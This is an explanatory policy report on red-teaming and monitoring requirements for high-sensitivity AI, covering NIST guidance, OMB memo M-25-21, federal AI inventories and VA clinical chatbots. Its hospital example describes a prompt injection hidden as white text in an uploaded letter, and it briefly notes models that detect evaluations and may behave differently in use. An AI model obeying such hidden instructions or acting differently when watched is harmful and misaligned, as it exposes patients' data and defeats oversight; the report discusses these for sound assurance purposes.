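# Red-teaming and continuous monitoring as minimum requirements for AI in high-sensitivity settings

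## What red-teaming and monitoring are, and what it means to require them

Red-teaming is structured testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. Continuous monitoring is repeated or automatic measurement of a system in use to detect failures, misuse and change. Governments, regulators and large customers increasingly want both from anyone who uses artificial intelligence in high-sensitivity settings. The term has no legal definition, but it describes uses such as clinical care, public benefits, policing, banking or power supply, where a failure can seriously affect someone's health, safety, rights, essential services or protected information. A minimum requirement is a practice that operators must follow for every covered system, whatever else they choose to do.

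### A hospital chatbot

In a hypothetical example, a hospital adds a chatbot to its patient website. The software company that supplies the chatbot is the provider, and the hospital that uses it is the deployer. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting likely next words. The hospital connects it to the appointment system and medication lists, so a patient can ask when to stop a blood thinner before surgery and get an answer that fits their own record.

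Before launch, the hospital hires a red team. One tester claims to be a patient's daughter and asks for test results. Another, a pharmacist, asks indirectly about overdoses, hoping to get a figure the chatbot should withhold. A third uploads a referral letter with a line of white text on a white background that tells the chatbot to list every appointment that day. This third test is a prompt injection, an attack that places hostile instructions inside material the system should only read.

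If the white text works in 6 of 300 attempts, the attack success rate is 2%. This rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, under a stated definition of success and a stated set of attempts. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, warn that a rate measured in one session may not reproduce, so testers need repeated runs to get even a rough estimate. They add that probes must fit the system's purpose, so a banking chatbot, for example, needs questions about banking. If the hospital's testers had spent all 300 attempts on bomb-making, the rate might have been zero, and they would have learned nothing about blood thinners. The success rate does not measure coverage, which is the share of relevant harms, users, conditions and components that the testing examined.

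Monitoring would be a poor way to find the white-text flaw, because such an attack might come once in two years and its log entry would look like any other upload. By the time anyone noticed, the appointments would already have been announced.

Now suppose the hospital changes its instructions on blood thinners in March, and nobody updates the document the chatbot draws its answers from. No tester could have found this error in January, because it did not exist. This is drift, a change in inputs, context or system behaviour after deployment that makes earlier test results less reliable. A weekly comparison of sampled answers with the current instructions would catch it. The same sampling might show that patients who write in Portuguese get worse answers, or that ward staff have started pasting the chatbot's replies into discharge letters, a use nobody planned for.

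Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give the general reasons why tests before release fall short. Testers mostly work in controlled environments. The same input can produce different outputs on different days. Researchers have also found models that can detect an evaluation, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use. The report divides monitoring into six categories, and each has an obvious counterpart at the hospital:

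- functionality: whether the answers are still right
- operations: whether the service stays up
- human factors: whether patients understand what they are reading
- security: whether anyone is attacking or misusing the system
- compliance: whether the hospital is keeping to privacy law
- large-scale impacts: whether the chatbot leaves patients better off

The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops, which were attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Rao and colleagues still list as open questions who should do the monitoring, what they should monitor, how often and by what methods. Practitioners therefore have not agreed on what a law requires when it simply orders "monitoring".

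Benchmarks and audits are easy to confuse with red-teaming and monitoring. A benchmark gives every system the same fixed set of questions and scores the answers by a set rule, whereas a red-teamer adapts each attempt to the system's last answer. The chatbot's provider might advertise a high score on medical licensing questions, which would be useful for comparing products, but those questions weren't written to test this hospital's chatbot. An audit compares an organisation or a system with stated criteria, often through its records. An auditor may never use the chatbot but may still discover that the red team reported the white-text flaw in January and that nobody fixed it.

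### From war games to purchasing rules

The term "red-teaming" comes from military planning, in which a "red" team played the enemy and attacked its own side's plans. Computer security specialists adopted the idea, using hired red teams that try to break into an organisation's network as a criminal would. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes the discipline that developed around this work, in which the parties agree on rules of engagement before anything starts, the team models a realistic adversary, and established procedures govern how it discloses what it finds.

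These inherited practices don't fully fit AI, for two reasons. Security teams traditionally worry about harm to the organisation, such as lost money or reputation, whereas a chatbot can harm the patient who trusts it. AI flaws are also harder to fix. A small code change often fixes an ordinary software flaw, but researchers have studied images altered to fool image classifiers for over a decade and made little progress on a fix. If a hospital's chatbot follows instructions in white text, there may be no patch, and the hospital may have to limit the damage in other ways, such as cutting off the chatbot's access to other patients' appointments.

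Sinha and colleagues also think that AI red-teamers have abandoned much of the practice of cyber red-teaming. They draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. None of the AI papers reported a planning stage before the engagement or a scan of the wider system, and none of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. These counts cover only what people wrote up, and actual practice may be better. But *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also finds that current efforts focus too narrowly on flaws in generative models. That focus could miss the weak point at the hospital, which may well be the link to the appointment system.

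Some oppose merging AI red-teaming with cybersecurity red-teaming, arguing that AI differs in kind from other software and that security habits would impose the wrong structure on a young field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route into a system, whether or not it runs through the AI. This seems right for the white text attack. It is less convincing when a chatbot gives a patient bad dosing advice without any attacker involved, and such errors are a large part of why hospitals worry about chatbots. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, has acknowledged that "AI red teaming" has no clear definition.

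In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which instructed NIST to develop guidelines covering AI red-teaming, IEEE Spectrum reported in 2024. In the same article, Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teams, said that red-teaming is meant to find flaws and fix them, but if the system keeps changing, "then we're just chasing the past."

The order did not make red-teaming a general condition of selling AI to the government. MITRE, a non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, proposed something close to that in *AI Red Teaming* (2024), a memo for the next administration. It wanted independent parties to red-team high-risk AI systems before any executive-branch agency acquired them, and again during adoption and operation. NIST and other agencies would write the standards, and the government would publish test reports where appropriate. MITRE claimed only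 that a system that has been red-teamed and repaired is "safer" in "the risk areas investigated".

### The voluntary framework

The closest thing to a common American reference on the subject is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released on 26 January 2023. NIST describes it on its website as "intended for voluntary use" and says that a revised version is in progress. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), explains the framework's four functions in plain words. Govern covers policy and organisational culture, Map means working out the risks in context, Measure means assessing and quantifying them, and Manage means acting on them.

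NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) is a companion volume on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. NIST wrote it under Biden's order, which the next administration revoked in January 2025 (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). NIST continues to maintain the framework.

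The profile lists twelve risks, from leaks of private data to "confabulation", the confident production of false content, and suggests actions to address them. NIST distinguishes four kinds of red team: members of the general public, experts in a field such as medicine, a combination of the two, and people working alongside generative AI. It notes that the quality of the results depends on the team's background and expertise. It suggests recording the instructions testers receive and verifying that the people who run structured feedback exercises, in which it includes red-teaming, are not directly involved in developing the same model.

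NIST also acknowledges the limits of testing before release. A high score on a professional licensing exam does not guarantee that a system is valid or reliable in that profession. Jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, do not systematically show whether its ordinary answers are sound. A hospital that only red-teamed its chatbot would still know little about how well it serves a well-meaning patient with a simple question.

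However, the profile would not work well as an enforceable rule. One suggested action is to "conduct adversarial testing at a regular cadence", which testing once every ten years would satisfy.

### What a requirement must specify

Anyone checking whether an organisation has met a red-teaming requirement needs to know which system it covers, who is responsible, which threats to test for, how often testing must happen, how independent the tester must be, what the pass mark is, and what follows a failure. Checking a monitoring requirement takes the same information, except that an alarm threshold replaces the pass mark.

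*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the safety policies that AI companies publish. One company's policy offered "Rigorous testing by internal security teams, supplemented by external experts, to identify weaknesses." The graders gave the company 10% for third-party replication of its safeguard tests, and objected that it gave no detail on process, methods or the expertise required. The table shows that sentence from the policy next to an invented clause for the hospital chatbot.

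| What a checker needs to know | The company's sentence | An invented clause for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| System covered | Not stated | The chatbot as patients use it, with its links to appointments and medication lists |
| Responsible party | Security teams do the testing; nobody answers for it | The hospital's chief medical officer |
| Threats | "Weaknesses" | Disclosure of another patient's data; unsafe dosing advice; hidden instructions in uploads |
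| Frequency | Not stated | Before launch, every six months, and within 14 days of any change to the model or connected data |
| Tester's independence | Outsiders supplement staff | Testers with no part in building, selling or running the chatbot |
| Pass mark | "Rigorous" | For each threat, 300 attempts: no disclosures, no hidden instruction obeyed, unsafe dosing advice at most 3 times |
| After a failure | Not stated | The hospital switches off the affected function within a day, until it passes a retest |

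An inspector could visit the hospital and establish in an afternoon whether it had complied with the invented clause. Doing no testing at all is probably the only thing that would breach the company's sentence.

The figures in the invented clause are arbitrary, and 300 attempts could still miss a flaw that appears once in several hundred. A fixed list of threats also goes out of date, and it encourages everyone to prepare only for the listed attacks. A sensible drafter would probably reserve some of the attempts for whatever the testers think of during testing, and accept that this part is harder to check.

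MITRE's proposal covers more of this list than the company's sentence does. It includes the type of system, the timing and the independence of the testers. MITRE sets no pass mark and does not say whether an agency could buy a system that had failed, but it was writing a short memo and left the standards to NIST and other agencies.

Prabhakar and colleagues have turned the question of wording into a score. Their framework is a method for comparing national AI policies, and one of its items rates what a country's official documents provide on red-teaming, in five steps:

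1. The documents do not mention red-teaming.
2. They encourage it without defining it.
3. They mention it and give some guidelines.
4. They clearly define the requirements.
5. They set comprehensive requirements, including specific methods and scenarios.

The scale measures only how detailed a policy is. Legal force is a separate item, on which the EU's AI Act would earn a 5 and Singapore's detailed but nonbinding guidance a 2. On red-teaming alone, the NIST profile would seem to deserve at least a 3, although hospitals don't have to follow it. Prabhakar and colleagues also state that they score what a policy provides on paper and do not estimate whether anyone complies. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which rates countries' testing capacity, looks for both official guidance and red-team results that domestic institutions have published on specific models.

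### Four levels of evidence

A good clause makes it possible to check whether a requirement was met, but someone still has to produce the evidence. The four levels below are this report's own ordering and do not come from any law or standard. Each later case ends with the level it reached.

1. **The organisation says it does the work.** The hospital's website states that it red-teams and monitors its chatbot.
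2. **It holds records of the work.** There is a contract with the testers, a dated list of their attempts, and a log of the weekly checks.
3. **The records show results against a stated pass mark.** The testers made 300 attempts to extract another patient's data, the limit was zero disclosures, and the count was zero.
4. **An independent party has inspected or repeated the work.** A regulator, or a laboratory with no stake in the result, has gone through the records or run the attacks again.

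The first level is declared practice, which a hospital can meet with a one-sentence statement. Demonstrated assurance is justified confidence that a system meets a stated requirement, based on evidence that someone else can inspect. It becomes possible at the third level if the hospital opens its records, and at the fourth level someone has inspected that evidence.

The levels rate the evidence about the chatbot rather than the chatbot itself. A hospital at level 1 may have an excellent system but careless paperwork. A hospital at level 4 may have passed an honest, independent test, but that test may have included no questions in Portuguese, or may have been run last year on a model the provider has since replaced.

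## US federal agencies and the minimum practices for high-impact AI

US federal agencies already work under minimum practices for risky uses of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, set out the current rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, usually cited as M-25-21. OMB issued the memorandum on 3 April 2025 and gave agencies a year to apply seven practices to every "high-impact" use of AI or stop using the AI.

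M-25-21 imposes duties only on agencies. OMB states that the memo creates no rights for the public, so an asylum seeker who suspects that nobody tested the software behind a decision has no legal claim under it. OMB and inspectors within government enforce the memo, with some help from journalists and researchers who read what agencies publish.

### Which uses count

AI is high-impact if an agency uses its output as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition covers effects on civil rights, privacy, health, critical infrastructure, sensitive assets such as classified information, and access to services and opportunities such as housing, credit, jobs and government services. It applies to each use of AI, so the same language model could be high-impact when it assesses visa applicants but not when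 it drafts press releases. OMB adds that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

Fifteen categories of AI use are presumed to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, determining eligibility for federal benefits, screening applicants for federal jobs, and controlling the movements of robots that could seriously injure someone. An official who decides that a use in one of these categories does not meet the definition of high-impact must put the reasons in writing and notify the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the official at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of each decision.

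M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, which OMB had issued under President Biden in March 2024. The older memorandum had two labels, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the old test covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, whereas the new one requires the AI to be a principal basis for it. For example, if a caseworker decides on a benefit claim after reading five documents and a fraud score, the score could easily influence the decision significantly without being a principal basis for it.

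### The seven practices

For each high-impact use, an agency must:

1. test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks
2. complete an impact assessment, which a reviewer from inside the agency but outside the development team then checks
3. monitor the system for poor performance and harmful effects
4. train the people who operate it
5. provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
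6. give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
7. let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

Red-teaming isn't one of the seven minimum practices in OMB's M-25-21, and the memo never uses the word. It does name deliberate manipulation as a source of risk, with the example of someone "purposefully inducing AI to misclassify an input", but none of the practices requires an agency to try this on its own system. An agency that ran only ordinary accuracy checks, using inputs that weren't designed to fool the system, would still count as having tested before deployment.

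When an agency can't look inside a system, the testing clause also allows it to query the service and observe the answers, or to give the vendor test data and accept the results the vendor sends back. In the second case, the vendor tests its own product, but with data the agency chose. This could come up often. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed uses whose inventory entries record who built them.

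The monitoring clause is better on substance because it describes drift fairly well. OMB wants monitoring designed to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system after deployment, and changes in the context or the data. But it requires "testing and periodic human review" only "where feasible", and doesn't explain who decides what is feasible or how often "periodic" is. As described earlier, NIST's researchers found no agreement among practitioners on how often to monitor, so OMB had no standard to copy.

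The hospital clause in the previous section answered seven questions that a checker would ask. M-25-21 answers some of them.

| What a checker needs to know | What M-25-21 provides |
|---|---|
| System covered | Every high-impact use, counting only the functions that rely on AI |
| Responsible party | The agency, with a signature from the official who accepts the risk |
| Threats | Harm to performance, security, privacy, civil rights or civil liberties |
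| Frequency | Before deployment, then "periodic", on a schedule the agency sets |
| Tester's independence | None required for tests; an uninvolved colleague reviews the impact assessment |
| Pass mark | None |
| After a failure | A plan to stop using AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level" |

The last two rows are the most problematic. OMB's firmest instruction is that an agency must "safely discontinue" a high-impact use that does not comply with the practices. But a use can comply with the testing practice and still perform badly in the test. An agency could find that its face-matching software picks the wrong person in one of every fifty searches, have an official sign to accept the risk, and keep the software running. OMB also tells agencies to stop when they can't properly reduce a risk, but each agency judges for itself whether it has reduced the risk properly.

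Red-teaming does appear briefly in a later memorandum, M-26-04. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI" and covers the large language models that agencies buy. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, user guides, and a way to report biased answers. An agency that wants more may also ask about other matters, including the vendor's use of red-teaming to guard against biased output. This optional question about red-teaming covers only bias, not security or dangerous advice. The only other reference is a footnote, which exempts work on general red-teaming standards from the memorandum.

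### Pilots and waivers

An agency can lawfully avoid the practices in several ways, one of which is to run a pilot. A pilot is exempt if it is of "limited scale and duration", the chief AI officer has certified it, and people can opt out where possible. The agency must still apply the practices "where practicable". OMB sets no maximum number of people or months, so a pilot could presumably cover a whole city for a year.

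To waive a practice for a specific system, the chief AI officer must determine in writing that following it would increase overall risk or would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this responsibility, must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and must certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver.

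Agencies have made little use of waivers. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) covers 20 compliance plans, 17 of which described a process for granting waivers. None of the agencies confirmed having granted one. The Department of Energy has since reported a waiver of independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it lists the tool as not high-impact, which means the tool would not need a waiver.

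Under the older memorandum, agencies got relief by asking for more time. BABL AI's company blog post *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* puts the number of uses with year-long extensions at 206. Agencies now have almost no waivers, more likely because officials who can argue that a use is not high-impact don't need one than because agencies find the practices easy to follow.

### National security systems

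M-25-21 does not apply to AI that forms part of a national security system. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the seven practices altogether, although OMB encourages these agencies to adopt them. The Department of Defense has to follow the practices for its other systems, but it does not have to publicly list its individual AI uses.

For national security systems, OMB refers agencies to other policies, such as the Defense Department's responsible AI strategy, the intelligence community's AI ethics principles, and Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapons. In December 2025, after the department had become the Department of War, OMB gave the same three examples and added that successor guidance would count too. These are the policies to check for testing and monitoring duties. OMB's seven practices don't fill any gaps in them, and the public inventory doesn't show whether anyone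 follows these policies.

### What happened on 3 April 2026

After the one-year deadline, journalists asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the results ranged from full compliance to no reply.

The Department of Labor reported that it had put all the practices in place and had paused or ended any use that fell short. Its new inventory listed one high-impact use, a program that removes personal information from documents. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) filled in the nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including software that helps review colonoscopy results, and moved four others back to development or retired them. The requirement to stop noncompliant uses may have contributed to those four changes, although FedScoop doesn't give the VA's reasons.

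A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact AI use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's updated inventory listed the monitoring protocols for that use as still in progress and the independent review as not completed. Both were due by 3 April if the system was in full use. The spokesperson may have had other safeguards in mind, and nothing here suggests that the system is unsafe, but anyone who relied on the statement would have believed that the work was finished.

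Other agencies relabelled some systems as not high-impact, which released those systems from the minimum practices. In April, the Energy Department relabelled two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that it had listed as high-impact and deployed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same with a records management system, while its one remaining deployed high-impact use had not yet met all the requirements. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) includes one file dated 7 April and another dated 4 May, so the agency was still revising its entries a month after the deadline.

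The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services neither answered FedScoop nor posted an update. Transportation's silence is odd because its 2025 compliance plan had described a review committee and a dedicated system for tracking determinations, waivers and risk plans. Homeland Security's silence matters more because its agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match their faces against a database, which is the sort of use the practices were written for. The department had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution didn't accept this as an excuse, since everyone had known the deadline for a year.

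Some of the late agencies eventually published, but Justice still had not when FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) appeared. The FBI, which is part of Justice, had disclosed nine deployed high-impact uses in January and had not completed the required practices for any of them. Its chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, described a review board that tests each use in various environments. She also mentioned 139 approved uses, compared with 50 in the January inventory. The FBI says the new approvals will appear in the next annual inventory.

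### Reading the inventory

Each agency has to list its AI uses every year, and OMB combines the lists. The 2025 edition contains 3,611 uses, of which agencies labelled 445 high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside tabulation built from OMB's own machine-readable file, counts the agencies' answers on each safeguard for those 445 uses:

| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not stated |
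|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 318 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 318 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 317 |

For the appeal process, agencies marked another 34 uses "not applicable".

Other analyses of the same OMB release allow a partial check of AI Analytics' figures. Brookings also counts 445 high-impact uses. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* matches AI Analytics on a separate group of 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Neither published a count of the monitoring answers, so those figures come only from AI Analytics. Basic totals also vary between accounts. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 56 submitting agencies, while Brookings counts 41. It also reports that the number of uses more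 than doubled in a year, because it starts from a lower figure for 2024.

Although 40 is only 9% of 445, agencies may monitor more than 9% of their high-impact AI, because most of the 445 answers are blank and many of the blanks were allowed. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to fill in the risk fields only for fully deployed high-impact uses. The inventory also includes pilots, systems in development, and retired systems. AI Analytics counts just 1,040 of all 3,611 uses as deployed. It doesn't give the same breakdown for the 445, so its table doesn't show how many of the 318 blanks should have been filled in.

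This effect could be large, judging by the VA's figures. The VA accounts for 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, and 90 of its uses were in deployment after its April update, which leaves about 125 that had nothing to report. Those 125 could account for about two-fifths of the 318 blanks without breaking any rule. This is a rough calculation that mixes two editions of the list, but it shows that the raw count of blanks proves little. The VA added the compliance fields to its own web page around the deadline, and OMB's combined file may contain the earlier version. If so, the file may also have blanks for the 90 deployed uses, which OMB's guidance did not allow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the VA's entries in the 2025 release had less detail than the year before, which would be consistent with OMB having used the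 earlier version.

The Brookings statistic is better because it covers only deployed high-impact uses, more than 85% of which lacked some of the required information. However, Brookings counted safeguards marked "in process" as lacking, and agencies were due to publish their lists in January, more than two months before the deadline for the practices themselves. The figure is therefore strong evidence that most agencies hadn't finished, or hadn't written up, the work in early 2026, but weaker evidence that they broke the rules in April.

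There has been no edition newer than the 2025 inventory to settle the matter. AI Analytics was still using that inventory when it rebuilt its register on 20 August 2026.

Completed fields also give the reader little information. OMB asks whether the agency has a process for monitoring, and the agency picks an answer from a menu. It also asks whether testing took place. No field records the date of the test, the number of attempts, the error rate, or any monitoring findings. An agency with an excellent testing programme could therefore give the same answers as one that ran a single quick check.

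### One inspector's visit to the tax agency

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), a watchdog over the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), examined five deployed high-impact systems that help the IRS choose what to work on. According to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026), two had no documented impact assessment, and the other three had assessments done under guidance older than M-25-21.

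IRS staff told the inspectors that they had checked the quality of the data and found it fit for use, but four of the five systems had no documentation of such testing. Missing documentation doesn't prove that nobody did the work, and the staff may well have done it. But nobody can repeat or challenge an undocumented check, and a new manager who inherits the system can't tell what it covered. Checks were needed because the internal web page for the data warehouse that supplies these systems advises users not to rely on its data, in place of the source systems, for operational decisions.

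The IRS agreed to finish impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline. The managers involved said that, as of July, the Treasury Department had given them no guidance on how to apply M-25-21.

The public inventory is also an unreliable guide to how many high-impact systems exist. The review's inspectors examined five deployed high-impact systems at the IRS alone, but AI Analytics finds only four high-impact uses in the whole Treasury, which includes the IRS. The IRS counted 225 AI uses of every kind in December 2025, while the public file shows 129 for the entire department. These differences may have an ordinary explanation, since agencies can report common office software collectively and withhold some entries from the public.

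### Changing the label

All seven practices apply only to uses labeled high-impact, so the decision about the label matters more than any single practice. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that had carried one of the old risk labels, 175 became high-impact and 32 did not. Another eight uses, which had not carried a risk label, became high-impact. The 32 downgraded uses included software for sorting threats reported to FBI field offices, and nine were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency's reason was that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision.

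Offices apply this test differently. Within Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement used it to remove systems from the high-impact category, while Customs and Border Protection kept the label on systems whose output it said was not the "sole basis" for a decision. Two Justice Department offices appear to have listed the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, one as high-impact and the other as not high-impact.

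The biggest change may come from hiring. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal personnel policy, told agencies that four common uses of AI in recruitment, including résumé screening, are generally not high-impact. ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* (2026) reports OPM's reasoning that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an authorised official independently reviews the supporting data and the reasoning before adopting the result. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, complained that agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact, which the rules never required.

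Starr is right about the rules. An agency that uses AI to draft a job advertisement shouldn't need an appeals process for it. Résumé screening is a harder case. If 400 people apply for a post, the software ranks them, and an official carefully reads only the top 20 files, then the official has independently reviewed 20 applicants and the software has decided the other 380 cases without human review. To meet OPM's condition, the official would have to read all 400 files, which would leave much less reason to buy the software. If agencies read the condition loosely, they will exempt a kind of system that OMB presumes to be high-impact. OMB also said that human oversight does not by itself take a use out of the high-impact category.

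Friedler would prefer to ask instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would be easier to apply consistently, but it would also cover a lot of harmless software, which is presumably why OMB didn't choose it.

### Should the practices be more specific?

There is a reasonable case for leaving the practices loosely defined. OMB argues that risk management should be proportionate to the expected risk, and federal systems differ widely. Testing the VA's colonoscopy software requires images in which doctors have already confirmed what is there, while testing the Labor Department's program for removing personal information requires documents with names planted in them. A missed tumour is also worse than a missed surname, so no single sample size or error rate would suit both systems. A fixed timetable would also waste effort on systems that hadn't changed.

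Numeric requirements could also be hard for agencies to meet. The 11 small agencies in the 2025 inventory averaged about five reported uses each, and few of them are likely to have a testing team. Brookings found that of more than 56,000 technical jobs the government had advertised since 2016, only about 1,600 mentioned AI skills. It also blames a risk-averse culture for slowing useful projects. If every requirement specified a number, cautious officials might abandon systems that would have helped people.

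Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, responded to the complaint about burden by telling FedScoop that the current practices largely repeat those of March 2024, so agencies had had two years to prepare. He argued that without these safeguards, systems lack real oversight and agencies can't confirm that the systems work. His argument is convincing about the deadline but doesn't settle how detailed the practices should be.

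OMB could keep the practices flexible and still make them checkable by letting each agency choose its own numbers and requiring it to publish them. M-25-21 already requires every impact assessment to include a schedule for reassessing the system and the procedures for testing it after a significant change. But OMB doesn't tell agencies to publish the assessments, and the inventory only records whether one exists. Adding three fields to the inventory, for the date of the last test, the result that would have counted as a failure, and the actual result, would take little work for an agency that had done the testing.

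OMB lets agencies withhold details that the law protects from disclosure, but it does not let them withhold information merely to avoid embarrassment. This largely addresses the objection that publishing some results would help people evade the system, particularly in policing.

So far, nearly all the public evidence is at the first of the four levels, where the organisation says it does the work. This includes the VA's 90 completed entries and Labor's assurance that nothing non-compliant is still running. The IRS review is the exception, because inspectors from outside the agency asked to see the records. Most of the systems lacked the data-quality records that would have put the IRS at the second level. No agency can reach the third level just by following M-25-21, because that level requires a pass mark and OMB doesn't ask for one.

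## Clinical chat tools at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

The VA's 90 completed entries for high-impact AI did not cover VA GPT or Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, two general-purpose chatbots that its clinical staff were using to draft medical notes. The VA's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), the department's independent watchdog, reviewed this use between October 2025 and February 2026. VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short advisory published on 15 January, warned of a "potential patient safety risk". VA OIG published its full findings on 11 June in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

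### The tools and their users

The VA built VA GPT itself and gives Copilot Chat to all staff. The VA allows staff to enter patient health information into both tools. For example, a clinician can paste in the transcript of a visit, add an instruction (a prompt) to write it up as a progress note, and copy the resulting draft into the patient's electronic record.

During the review, neither tool could search the web, so their knowledge was out of date. The VA has since reported that Copilot Chat can search the web. This should help with recent drug warnings, but it may also expose the tool to prompt injections in pages written by strangers. Any tests of the earlier version would provide little evidence about this risk.

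Nobody knows how many clinicians use the chatbots for patient care, because the VA has no means of measuring it. Two published user counts do not separate clinicians from other staff. The VA says it has signed up more than 95,000 users for VA GPT, according to MeriTalk's *VA Reports 367 AI Use Cases in 2025 as Deployments Expand*, but it describes the tool as an aid for administrative tasks. Military Times' *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (2026) gives a figure of more than 50,000 staff for commercial AI products, which include Grammarly and programming tools as well as Copilot Chat.

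The inspectors could give only a rough indication of staff interest. Over 90 days, two AI discussion sites on the VA's internal Microsoft Teams network had 10,997 and 4,835 active users. Some news outlets reported that more than 15,000 staff were using the chatbots. Bureaucracy Times' blog post *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) suggests that the outlets had added the two numbers. These figures count users of the discussion sites rather than the chatbots, and some people may have used both sites.

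### What the inspectors examined

The inspectors interviewed leaders, read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes, and searched the VA's patient safety reports. Their best evidence of clinical use came from an app that two employees had built on one of the Teams sites for staff to share prompts. The inspectors classed 79 of its 135 prompts as clinical. Of these, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarising patient care and 6 for other purposes.

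The collection shows that staff were writing prompts for clinical work and sharing them on a site run by the VA's own AI team. It doesn't show how common clinical use is, because people who upload prompts are probably keener than their colleagues, and any given prompt might have been used a thousand times or never. The VA also offered training on generative AI in health care and instructions for writing clinical documentation with VA GPT, so it openly supported at least some clinical use.

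The review's published methods include no tests of the chatbots and no comparison of finished notes with what happened during the visits. The review therefore provides good evidence about how the VA managed the tools but almost none about how well they worked.

The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other material. Graham (2026), in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*, reports that the watchdog also uses it for inspections of VA hospitals. For the chatbot review, the inspectors used standardised prompts that had been peer-reviewed and evaluated, then checked the output against the source material. They stated that their use was not high-impact, because AI was not the principal basis for any decision.

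### The label that decides

M-25-21 requires its seven minimum practices only for AI labeled high-impact. The VA gave that label to Ambient AI Scribe, a tool it is piloting that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the note. It did not give the label to the two chatbots, so the memorandum did not require the practices for those tools, and the VA did not apply them.

| | Ambient AI Scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
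|---|---|---|
| Source material | The conversation during the visit | Whatever the clinician pastes in, such as a transcript |
| Output | A draft note | A draft note, a summary or anything else the user requests |
| Classed as high-impact | Yes | No |
| Testing before deployment | Required | Not required |
| Monitoring for errors and harm | Required | Not required |

The VA's other classifications make the decision harder to explain. Its high-impact uses include one called "Summarization of Clinical Data", as Government Executive noted, which sounds like what 17 of the shared prompts did. They also include the chatbot on the VA's public website, which helps veterans find information and complete tasks. On paper, that chatbot had more safeguards than one that drafts notes a veteran's next doctor will read.

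OMB's definition depends on how an agency uses the output, but the VA seems to have classified the tools by what they were designed for. One of its AI leaders told the inspectors, correctly, that "VAGPT and Copilot Chat are not purpose-built as clinical solutions." But most of the shared clinical prompts had them do much the same work as the scribe.

### The search engine comparison

VA leaders told the inspectors that the chatbots were like search engines and that users were responsible for how they used them. The comparison works reasonably well when a doctor asks VA GPT for the common side effects of a drug. Doctors often look things up online, search results can be wrong, and nobody expects a hospital to run an impact assessment on every search.

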